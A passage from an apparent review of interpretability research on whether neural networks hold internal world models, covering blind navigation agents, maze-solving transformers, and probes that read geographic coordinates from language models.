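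This is much weaker evidence than the chess results. An accuracy of 87% means about four of 32 squares are wrong, compared with eight for an untrained network. Joshi and colleagues did no interventions and describe probe accuracy as only a weak signal of a world model. The collection of human games is also very small for a network with 25 million parameters. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, enough to go through every game more than 2,000 times, so some of the legal play may come from memorization.

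### General language models

Chess-GPT was trained only on chess games, whereas general language models learn chess from game records mixed in with their other training text, and some play it well. Karvonen began his project after learning that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo, several hundred points above the level Chess-GPT later reached.

Researchers have mostly tested these models by their answers, not by probing their activations. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) avoids probes because they need access to a model's internals and have to be fitted to each model separately. It asks a model for the position that results from a list of moves, then compares the legal moves in that position with those in the true one, so a misplaced piece counts for more if it changes which moves are legal.

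*ChessQA* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which language models had to convert a list of moves into an exact board and made errors over long games. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models on chess by reinforcement learning, with and without a list of the legal moves in the prompt, and concluded that the models had little chess knowledge of their own. Both findings predate the current generation of models. They also concern what a model can write when asked, but a model might represent a board well enough to choose a move without being able to describe it.

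## Do navigation agents build maps in memory?

Unlike the chess and Othello transformers, a recurrent network that steers a robot through a building can use an earlier sensor reading only if its memory vector has kept it. If such a network navigates an unfamiliar building well, its memory may contain a map.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, looked for maps in the memories of simulated robots that can't see, hear or feel and sense only their own movement. They limited the robots to this one sense because an agent that can navigate by landmarks, smells or the stars, as animals can, may not need a map.

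### The task and the score

The agent is a simulated cylindrical robot, 20 centimetres wide, that moves through 3D scans of real houses. At the start of an episode, it receives the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it has at most 2,000 steps. At each step, the agent receives the goal, its last action, and its exact position and heading relative to the start. These inputs always give it the direction of the goal, but no information about the walls in between.

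The network is an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Toshniwal and colleagues compared with a transformer in chess. Its memory holds 3,072 numbers, which start at zero in every episode, and nothing in its design resembles a map. Training rewards each step by how much it shortens the walking distance to the goal, with a bonus for stopping in the right place. Walking distance depends on the walls, so the reward reflects the layout of the training houses. But the network never receives the reward as an input, and the test houses are new to it. Any information in its memory about a test house must therefore come from the current episode.

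An episode counts as a success if the agent chooses to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. Success alone doesn't distinguish a direct route from a long search, so the researchers also used a measure that Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, had proposed. SPL, or success weighted by path length, is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary, or if it succeeds half the time and takes the shortest route when it does. Wijmans and colleagues multiply the score by 100.

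SPL ignores time spent turning on the spot. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also warns against comparing SPL scores between sets of episodes with very different route lengths, since a small deviation lowers the score more on a short route. It recommends replacing SPL if a better measure is found.

The test consisted of 1,008 episodes in 18 houses, with shortest routes of up to 30 metres.

| Agent | Success | SPL |
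|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Wall-following algorithm | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

The wall-following algorithm heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets past. The researchers gave it an unfair advantage by supplying the better direction, left or right, at every wall. It still walked more than twice as far as necessary on a typical route, while the blind agent's successful routes were about one and a half times the shortest length. Other researchers trained the depth-camera agent, using a larger collection of houses.

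### Walls and collisions

The blind agent also spends most of its time near walls, although training rewards it for taking short routes. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that following walls is sensible for an agent that doesn't know the house and can find obstacles only by bumping into them. To test whether unfamiliarity with the house matters, they trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents didn't follow walls and took nearly the shortest possible routes, with an SPL of 99, but they never reached the goal in any other house.

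To follow a wall, the agent has to detect when it hits one, but it has no collision sensor. It can infer a collision if it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, and the probe was right 98% of the time in new houses. They then retrained it with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero and kept the ten memory units with the largest weights. Those ten units, out of 3,072, were enough for 96% accuracy.

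When the researchers plotted the activity of these ten units in two dimensions, it fell into four clusters, one of collisions, one of forward moves without a collision, and two of turns. The network has evidently learned to detect collisions without a sensor for them. The researchers compare the probe's accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer would beat 50% unless exactly half the actions were collisions. They also didn't report changing these units to see whether the agent would act as if it had hit a wall, so the probe doesn't establish that the agent uses them to steer.

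### How far back the memory reaches

A record of the last collision is far from a map, so the researchers tested how much of the past the agent needs. At every step they erased its memory and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

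This test puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, because a shortened history looks like an episode that began somewhere else. Some of the drop in performance might come from the unfamiliar situation rather than missing information, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a limited memory from the beginning. These did better than agents whose memory was cut after training, but even with 256 steps of memory, the most the researchers could feasibly train, they did worse than agents with unlimited memory. The agent does seem to use information from hundreds of steps ago, although the exact figure of 1,000 is less certain.

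### Transplanting a memory

The main experiment uses an idea from a 1973 study of chimpanzees. A person carried a chimpanzee around while hiding food, and the animal later collected the food by shorter routes than the person had taken. In the network version, one agent walks from a start S to a goal T. The researchers then copy its final memory into a second agent at S and have that agent go to T.

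The researchers call the second agent a probe agent. It is a complete navigation agent with the same design as the first, not a probe that reads a board from activations. They train it separately, always starting it with a memory from the first agent, so it can learn to use what the memory contains. This training does not affect the first agent.

With the inherited memory, the probe agent reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with the first agent's 62.9. It took more direct routes and rarely followed walls. It did equally well, within the margin of error, on the return trip from T to S, so the memory isn't just a list of actions to repeat in order.

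Two controls help explain the improvement:

- The first control gives the probe agent a memory of zeros. This shows how well it does without any inherited information, in case the second task is easier for some other reason.
- The second uses the memory of an untrained network that the researchers moved along the first agent's route. This tests whether any LSTM, even one with random weights, would store enough about the route to help.

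The two controls performed about equally well, and both scored 13 points lower on SPL and 4 points lower on success than the probe agent with the trained memory. The memory's useful content therefore depends on training, not just on the architecture.

The controls also show that the difference between 62.9 and 85.0 overstates the value of the memory. A probe agent with an empty memory must have scored about 72, nine points more than the first agent. About three of those nine points arise because the researchers had to drop the episodes in which the first agent never reached T. Whatever explains the rest, the inherited memory contributes only about 13 of the 22 points.

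The same caution applies to the comparison with sighted agents, from which Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the blind agent's memory is as valuable as vision. The best sighted agent reached an SPL of about 84, but the sighted agents are in the house for the first time, while the probe agent benefits from an earlier visit.

### A map or a tidied route?

The probe agent could improve on the first agent's route even if the memory contains no map. If the memory contains only the route with the detours left out, an agent that followed it would take a shorter path than the first agent and could also follow it backwards.

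The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any part of a route that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one in 62% of the episodes, with an average length of 8.2 metres. They then measured how far the first agent's path strayed from the probe agent's path, and subtracted how far the probe agent's path strayed from the first agent's. This difference is large when the first agent's path has loops that the probe agent's path lacks. It was 0.52 metres with the trained memory, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 for the controls, so the probe agent cuts out detours.

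Wijmans and colleagues looked for shortcuts through unexplored space in the episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average. They measured the distance from each point on the probe agent's path to the nearest point on the first agent's path. The average was 0.32 metres on the way to T and 0.55 metres on the way back, whereas an exact copy of the route would give zero. They take this as evidence that the memory supports inferences about places the first agent never visited, such as the diagonal of a room when it had walked along two sides.

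These distances are small, however. The first is only slightly longer than a single forward step. They are averages, so some shortcuts may be much longer, but the probe agent generally stays close to where the first agent walked. A memory of the route and some free space around it would explain this at least as well as a floor plan of the house.

A better test would send the probe agent to a third place that the first agent had passed on the way. The neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined a cognitive map partly by the ability to reach a goal from any starting point. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish this ability. They use "map" to mean any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts.

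In another version of the experiment, the researchers also switched off the probe agent's position sensor. The agent then had to track its own position, including after collisions, using only the inherited memory and its previous actions. It often completed journeys of up to 5 metres, but this required extra rewards during training, including one for turning in the right direction. The result is relevant to a transition model because the agent has to work out how each action changes its position. But the researchers trained the probe agent to do this, so the result isn't evidence that the first agent does the same when its sensor already supplies its position.

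### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to turn the first agent's final memory into a floor plan, drawn as a grid seen from above with each cell marked as free floor or not. The decoder had to predict only cells within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. The test houses were new to both the agent and the decoder.

They scored each map by intersection over union, which is the area that both the predicted and true maps mark as free, divided by the area that at least one of them marks as free. The average was 32.5% for maps decoded from the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for those from an untrained agent's. If the true and predicted maps each had 100 free cells, they would share about 49 of them at a score of 32.5% and about 22 at 12.5%. The trained agent's maps are rough, but much better than the untrained agent's.

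The decoder also adds information it learned in training. After an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often predicted a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent might never have touched that second wall. The decoder had learned from thousands of routes in other houses that corridors have two sides. Wijmans and colleagues say that the agent's memory is necessary for these predictions but not sufficient.

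The untrained control partly addresses this problem. Its decoder was trained on the same houses and could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point gap must come from the memories. But the trained memory may just preserve the agent's route better, and the decoder may infer the walls from that route. Garg's record of who placed each Othello disc suggests a stricter control, giving a decoder only the route. We could conclude that the agent had worked out something about the house beyond where it had walked only if the map decoded from its memory were better than the map decoded from the route.

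### What the memory leaves out

Wijmans and colleagues trained further decoders to predict from the memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders that received the memory from an unrelated episode. The errors were larger for positions on a detour than for the rest of the route. A full plan of the house would include dead ends, but training evidently favours keeping what helps the agent reach its goal.

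The researchers give this as one reason the probe agent takes shorter routes: it can't retrace a detour that the memory no longer contains. The shortcuts are therefore weaker evidence of a map, because some of them may result from missing information rather than reasoning about the layout.

Decoders could also predict the agent's position about ten steps ahead. Over longer periods they did no better than chance, mainly because they failed to predict when the agent would turn back. This is expected if the agent discovers obstacles by walking into them, because it wouldn't take a route it could already tell was blocked.

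### Agents that can see

Most successful navigation networks have cameras, and many have no component designed to hold a map. Wijmans and colleagues proposed that these networks do so well because they build maps in memory anyway. However, when the researchers tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map.

| Measure | Trained agent's memory | Untrained agent's memory |
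|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained memory does better on intersection over union (the first row) and worse on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of free and blocked cells that the decoder gets right. The two measures can disagree when a decoder marks too much of the map as free. Suppose 43 of every 100 cells are free and a decoder marks all 100 as free. Its intersection over union is 43%, because 43 of the 100 cells it marks really are free. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, because it gets every free cell right and every blocked cell wrong. The decoder for the untrained memory may be doing something close to this, in which case its higher intersection over union means little.

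The trained memory therefore probably contains some information about the layout, but 61.8% is weak. The first row isn't comparable to the blind agent's 32.5%, because the researchers tested the two agents in different houses. They also couldn't repeat the memory transplant, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a probe agent almost no room to improve.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. A blind agent has to remember where a wall is to avoid hitting it again, while an agent with a camera can look. This is plausible and fits the finding that the blind agent's memory keeps little about detours. But the experiment doesn't test it, because the sighted agent differed from the blind one in its network and training houses as well as its senses. A fairer test would be to train otherwise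 identical agents with cameras of progressively shorter range. If the conjecture is right, the decoded maps should improve as the range shrinks.

The failure to decode a detailed floor plan doesn't rule out other kinds of map. Wijmans and colleagues mention that a sighted agent might store only which places connect to which, and rely on its camera for the details. But until someone finds such a representation, their explanation of why networks without a mapping component succeed is much better supported for blind agents than for the sighted ones it was meant to explain.

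Sighted agents do seem to remember some local information. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained agents with cameras in simulated rooms and used decision trees to predict facts about the surroundings from the agents' memories. When the task was to find a type of object, the agents encoded which nearby spots they could reach and where they had already been. When the task was to reach a given point, they encoded their progress towards it and relied less on what they saw. Wijmans and colleagues used the second task, which may be another reason they found so little of the floor plan.

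*Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) suggests that a harder task may not be enough to produce a map. Its agents had to find several objects in turn, so remembering where things were would have helped. A sighted recurrent agent with no built-in map succeeded in 16.7% of episodes when it learned from reward alone, and in 43.0% when it was also trained to predict spatial facts such as the direction and distance of objects. The agent's memory could hold useful spatial information, but reward alone hadn't led the network to store enough of it.

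An agent with a very narrow view falls between the blind and sighted cases. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on mazes of ten by ten cells, where it could see only a three-by-three area at a time. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start but kept its memory, and its routes became shorter with each attempt. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. They then identified the directions in its memory that correlated best with the shape of its routes. Disturbing these directions doubled the length of its routes and halved its success rate.

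Disturbing the maze agent's memory is an intervention, which the work on blind agents lacks, but it is a weaker kind than editing the Othello network's internal board. Changing one disc on that board led the network to produce moves that the new board allowed. The disturbance to the maze agent only made it perform worse, which could happen whether those directions in its memory describe the maze or just the agent's upcoming route. To show that they describe the maze, one would have to add a wall to the memory and see the agent walk around it.

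### Grid-like units

Other researchers had already compared artificial networks with the brain's system for tracking position. Mammals have grid cells, neurons that become active when the animal is at any of many locations arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to track their position in a flat arena from their velocity. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others became active along borders or in bands. Biologists have found all of these types in the brain. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in an LSTM trained on a similar task, and built a navigation agent that used them.

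Cueva and Wei trained their networks to work out where they were, whereas Wijmans and colleagues gave their blind agents the exact position and rewarded them only for reaching a goal. The blind agents therefore have less need for a grid-like code, and Wijmans and colleagues left open whether they have one. Unlike a floor plan, such a code doesn't include the walls, and it can specify a position in an empty arena just as well as in a house.

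It is also unclear how readily grid-like units emerge. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, finds good support for the idea that they result from training a network to represent position efficiently and to update that position from movement. But whether they appear depends heavily on the details of training. According to *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), hexagonal patterns depend on adjusting the velocity input so that steps of equal length change the network's activity equally in every direction. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), one change to the network cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. Another left none that met the usual criterion, although place cells, which respond to a single location, still appeared.

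Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour in networks that had learned tasks with no spatial content. A grid-like unit therefore suggests that a network may represent position, but researchers still have to show that the network uses the unit for that purpose.

### Transformers that solve mazes

For navigation, the clearest evidence that a network uses a decoded layout comes from transformers that receive a maze as text. The text lists every pair of connected cells in random order, followed by a start and a goal, and the network has to write out the path. It doesn't need to explore, or to infer the layout from journeys as a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes would. The question is whether it turns the list into a representation of the maze that its later layers can use.

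*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) trained linear probes on the activations at the single token that marks the start of the path. By the second layer, the probes could decode the maze's walls from that one vector. However, attempts to change the path by editing activations along such probe directions had little success.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found a way to make the edits work. They trained two six-layer transformers on small mazes with no loops, so each maze had exactly one solution. The networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes. Each maze is written as text, with a semicolon after each pair of connected cells. Attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells to the semicolon's position, so a single vector contains the whole connection.

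To find out how the networks store these connections, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels, so it avoids the problem that arose in Othello when researchers chose the wrong ones. One transformer had a single feature for each connection. The other used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures, because an edit along a probe's direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

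They then switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, and the network could produce a path through the new opening. Switching a feature off to close an opening worked less well. In the transformer with two features per connection, adding a connection succeeded in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The removals failed because the mazes used to test them had more connections than the training mazes, and the network couldn't solve them even before the edit.

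When Spies and colleagues added an extra connection to the text describing the maze, the input became too long and the network failed. When they instead added the connection by switching on its feature, the network could sometimes solve the larger maze. The later layers can therefore work with a maze that the network cannot read as text.

The connections that the probes and features recover here are less remarkable than the colours of Othello discs, because the input already contains every connection, just as a list of Othello moves contains the occupied squares. The edits show that the later layers use this information to choose a path. They don't show how the network finds the path, and in particular whether it searches through alternatives. Researchers have studied that question more closely in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

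## Do language models hold a map of the real world?

The dispute over surface statistics began with language models, but most of the evidence so far comes from networks that learned only from games, journeys or mazes. Although a general language model has no single board to track, it reads about many places whose locations are easy to look up. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the first large test of whether such a model holds a map, by trying to extract one from its activations.

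### From names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark studied two families of models trained to predict the next token of ordinary text: Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They compiled six lists. Three were of places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three were of historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines, each with a date. The world list includes cities, lakes and buildings, but leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model may have learned nothing about them.

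The researchers ran each name through the model and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. About a quarter of the world place names ended with a state or province, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County". The state still appears in the name, so attention heads can carry it to the last token.

An Othello probe sorts squares into three states, but latitude and longitude are numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which finds the table of weights W that minimizes

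‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude. The first term measures the errors of the predictions, AW. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual places, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best weights have an exact formula,

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The two columns of Ŵ are directions in the residual stream, one for latitude and one for longitude.

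R² measures how well the probe predicts coordinates for place names held back from fitting. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the average coordinates for every place. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table shows results at 60% of each model's depth.

| Model and probe | World | United States | New York City |
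|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B, linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B, linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B, nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

A nonlinear probe does almost no better than a linear one, so the coordinates are about as easy to read with a linear probe as the Othello board is with the right labels. R² is higher in larger models, and it rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The Llama models do much better than the Pythia models, probably because they were trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. Places in New York are the hardest to locate, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of the schools, bridges and churches there are obscure.

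Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference to the score. The model seems to retrieve the location whenever it reads the name, even when the text doesn't require it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than the researchers had expected.

Even with an R² of 0.9, the map is coarse. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B and got nearly the same R². Only half of the predictions examined fell within about 760 kilometres of the right place, an error large enough to put many places in the wrong country.

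### What if the model knows only the country?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the most serious objection to their result. The model might store no positions, only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for every country. A probe for latitude could then learn a weight of 46 for France, 36 for Japan and −38 for Argentina. Together with a similar probe for longitude, it would put every French place in the middle of France, and the plotted predictions would look like a map of the world. But the geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probes, and the model would have supplied only the country of each place.

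Barenholtz tested how well a probe could do from the country alone by giving each test place the average coordinates of its true country. This yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.911 of the largest Llama-2 model. The Llama-2 result therefore doesn't require the model to encode location more precisely than by country.

The score of 0.864 within the United States requires information more specific than the country, since all of those places are in one country. The same objection applies to states, though, because the model might store only the state each place is in.

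Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection by leaving out one country at a time, fitting the probe on places everywhere else, and then applying it to the missing country. If the model stored only country membership, the probe would have no useful weight for the missing country's direction and could do little better than guess.

They measured the result by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the averages for the 70-billion-parameter model.

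| Places | Region included in fitting | Region left out | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 | one country |
| United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | one state |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | one borough |

For the world and the United States, the errors grow but stay far below 0.5. When the researchers plotted the left-out countries, the probe usually placed them in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees.

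Doing better than guessing on a country the probe has never seen is weak evidence of a map, because the model might store which larger groups a place belongs to, as well as its country. If the probe has never seen Peru, the model's activations for Peruvian places may still share directions for "South America", "Spanish-speaking" and "Andean" with those for places in Bolivia and Ecuador. The probe could use these directions to put Peru in roughly the right part of the world, even if the model had no map. Guessing is also a low standard, since someone who knew only the continent of each place would easily beat it.

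When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, R² for Llama-2-7B fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. These scores don't necessarily show that the model lacks a map, because the test may be too hard for a linear probe. With the Americas left out, the probe trains on almost no longitudes in their range and has to extrapolate from the rest of the world. If the model's map is curved, a linear fit to four continents will predict the fifth badly even if the map is good.

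Positions within a country are more informative, because a probe can't predict them from country membership alone. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when he removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had probably fitted mainly the large differences between countries and missed some of the detail within them. The activations do contain some information about where a place lies within its country, although that could again be membership of a region or province.

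Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether the same direction encodes location for different kinds of place. They fitted probes on data that left out one kind, such as natural landmarks, and then tested them on the kind left out. The proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model seems to encode the latitudes of lakes and cities along mostly the same direction.

### Space and time neurons

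The rest of the network might not use the direction a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found such neurons for both places and dates, and call them space neurons and time neurons. A space neuron's weights alone predict location fairly well. This partly answers the country-membership objection, because the model learned those weights only by predicting text, not by fitting coordinates.

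To test whether such neurons affect the output, the researchers took a time neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at different values. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted.

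The test concerns dates, and there is no equivalent for places. The researchers ran a simpler test on two space neurons and two time neurons. They set each neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, then listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were in descriptions of climate, including the code for a tropical savanna. In the worst case, the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its normal value. For the other space neuron, the correct word was "Europe" in five of the ten, including one in a sentence about one of the continent's tallest volcanoes.

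These neurons evidently help with text about places, but they may not represent coordinates. "Tropical" is only correlated with latitude, and "in Europe" is the kind of membership feature that the objection is about. Ten worst cases are also weak evidence of how much a neuron matters on average.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses these representations as part of a larger causal model for inference and prediction, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown this. No experiment in their paper tests whether the model uses its map to work out a distance or a direction.

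### Geography from word statistics

Researchers had found geographic information in word counts long before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied 50 large American cities using samples of three newspapers from the 1990s. They counted which words occurred in which paragraphs and compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Cities that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers then placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together, without using any geographic coordinates.

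The resulting layout only loosely resembled the real map, with correlations of 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The method also recovers only relative positions. As Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, nothing in such a layout distinguishes the real map from one with north and south reversed. A probe can learn which way is north because it is trained on true coordinates.

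Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, fitted probes to the vectors of 3,527 cities. They compared early transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Word2Vec did about as well as the transformers. Predicted locations were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, accurate enough to identify a city's continent but not much more. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the transformers were too small. The largest had about 345 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2.

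Barenholtz made the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places. He replaced the model's activations with fixed word vectors, averaging them when a name had several words. He also tried fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris, Texas, from Paris, France. The last column gives the within-country correlation for latitude.

| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Within countries |
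|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

A probe can therefore reach more than half of Llama-2's R² using vectors that no network has processed. Barenholtz looked at which words made this possible. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words specifies a longitude.

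The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² uses squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can lower it a lot. Pythia is usually much closer to the right place but must sometimes be badly wrong. Barenholtz also notes that the article vectors have an unfair advantage, because they identify the place from the start, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which place it is.

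His conclusion is only about what decoding can prove. If fixed vectors pass most of the same test, passing it can't show that a language model has gone beyond associations between words. The comparison doesn't explain Llama-2's remaining lead. The largest model he tested also has a tenth of the parameters of the model that produced Gurnee and Tegmark's best results.

### Why word statistics have the shape of a map

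Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of why these vectors contain geography at all. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d).

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two names, P(i, j) is how often they appear near each other, d is the distance between the places, and C is some function of d.

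They prove that, for evenly spaced places, the numbers in each word's vector then vary like waves across the map. For towns along a straight road, one number rises slowly over most of the road's length, another goes up and down once, and later ones go up and down faster. The slowest wave gives a town's rough position. A linear probe can straighten this wave by adding the faster ones in the right proportions, and each one it adds makes the predicted position more precise.

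American states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the expected patterns for them numerically. They found similar patterns in word vectors and inside large language models, but the proofs apply only to word vectors. The theory doesn't cover how a language model adjusts its representation of a word to the context.

The patterns can persist even when the most obvious evidence is missing. Karkada and colleagues removed from the statistics every case in which two months occur together. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. The researchers argue that geography works the same way, because many ordinary words are tied to particular regions.

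The original result was so interesting because of the contrast between surface statistics and a map. The theory weakens that contrast, since statistics about which words occur together can have the layout of a map once they are compressed. The more useful question is then whether the model uses that layout.

### Does the model use its map?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in *muddles about models*, soon after their paper appeared. He accepts their measurements but denies that a correlation with location amounts to a model of the world. He writes that you don't need a language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. He also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noticed that the published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

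Davis proposes asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe places in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the model works out distances from this map, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. For example, if the probe places a city too close to Europe, the model should underestimate its distance to Lisbon. Davis strongly doubts that the model will make these errors. If he is right, the model doesn't use the positions that the probe reads, although it might still use better ones that a single linear fit to the whole globe fails to recover.

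A model's written answers can be far more precise than the locations a probe recovers. In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), GPT-4o gave the coordinates of two locations with typical errors of 268 and 317 metres. That accuracy can't come from a map with errors of hundreds of kilometres. The model may have memorized the coordinates, since many web pages list them for well-known places, and memorized coordinates wouldn't be evidence of a map either.

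Davis also complains that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, so neighbouring islands on either side of the 180th meridian appear at opposite edges of the map. This is a fault of the probe, since ridge regression can only predict longitude as a plain number. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) instead fitted probes to minimize distance over the surface of a sphere, and the resulting map separated countries more clearly. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) directly examines whether embeddings reflect that longitude is circular, but its method gives only imprecise coordinates.

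Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the map changes the output. They used the gradient method from the first Othello experiments to edit the activations for a city's name in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they edited earlier activations to bring the probe's reading closer to the city's true coordinates. Edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. They then edited Tokyo's activations so that the probe read the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer.

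In the second experiment, GPT-Neo had to predict the country after a city's name and the words "is located in the country of". Moving the activations closer to the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help.

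The collapse is weaker evidence that the model uses a map than it appears. Edits towards the true coordinates stop once the probe reads them correctly, but under the usual squared-error measure, edits away from them have no stopping point and can push the activations far outside their normal range. That could ruin the model's predictions whether or not it uses a map. The Tokyo edit is a better test because, as with the Othello edits, it should produce a particular new answer if the model uses a map. The effect was in the right direction but small.

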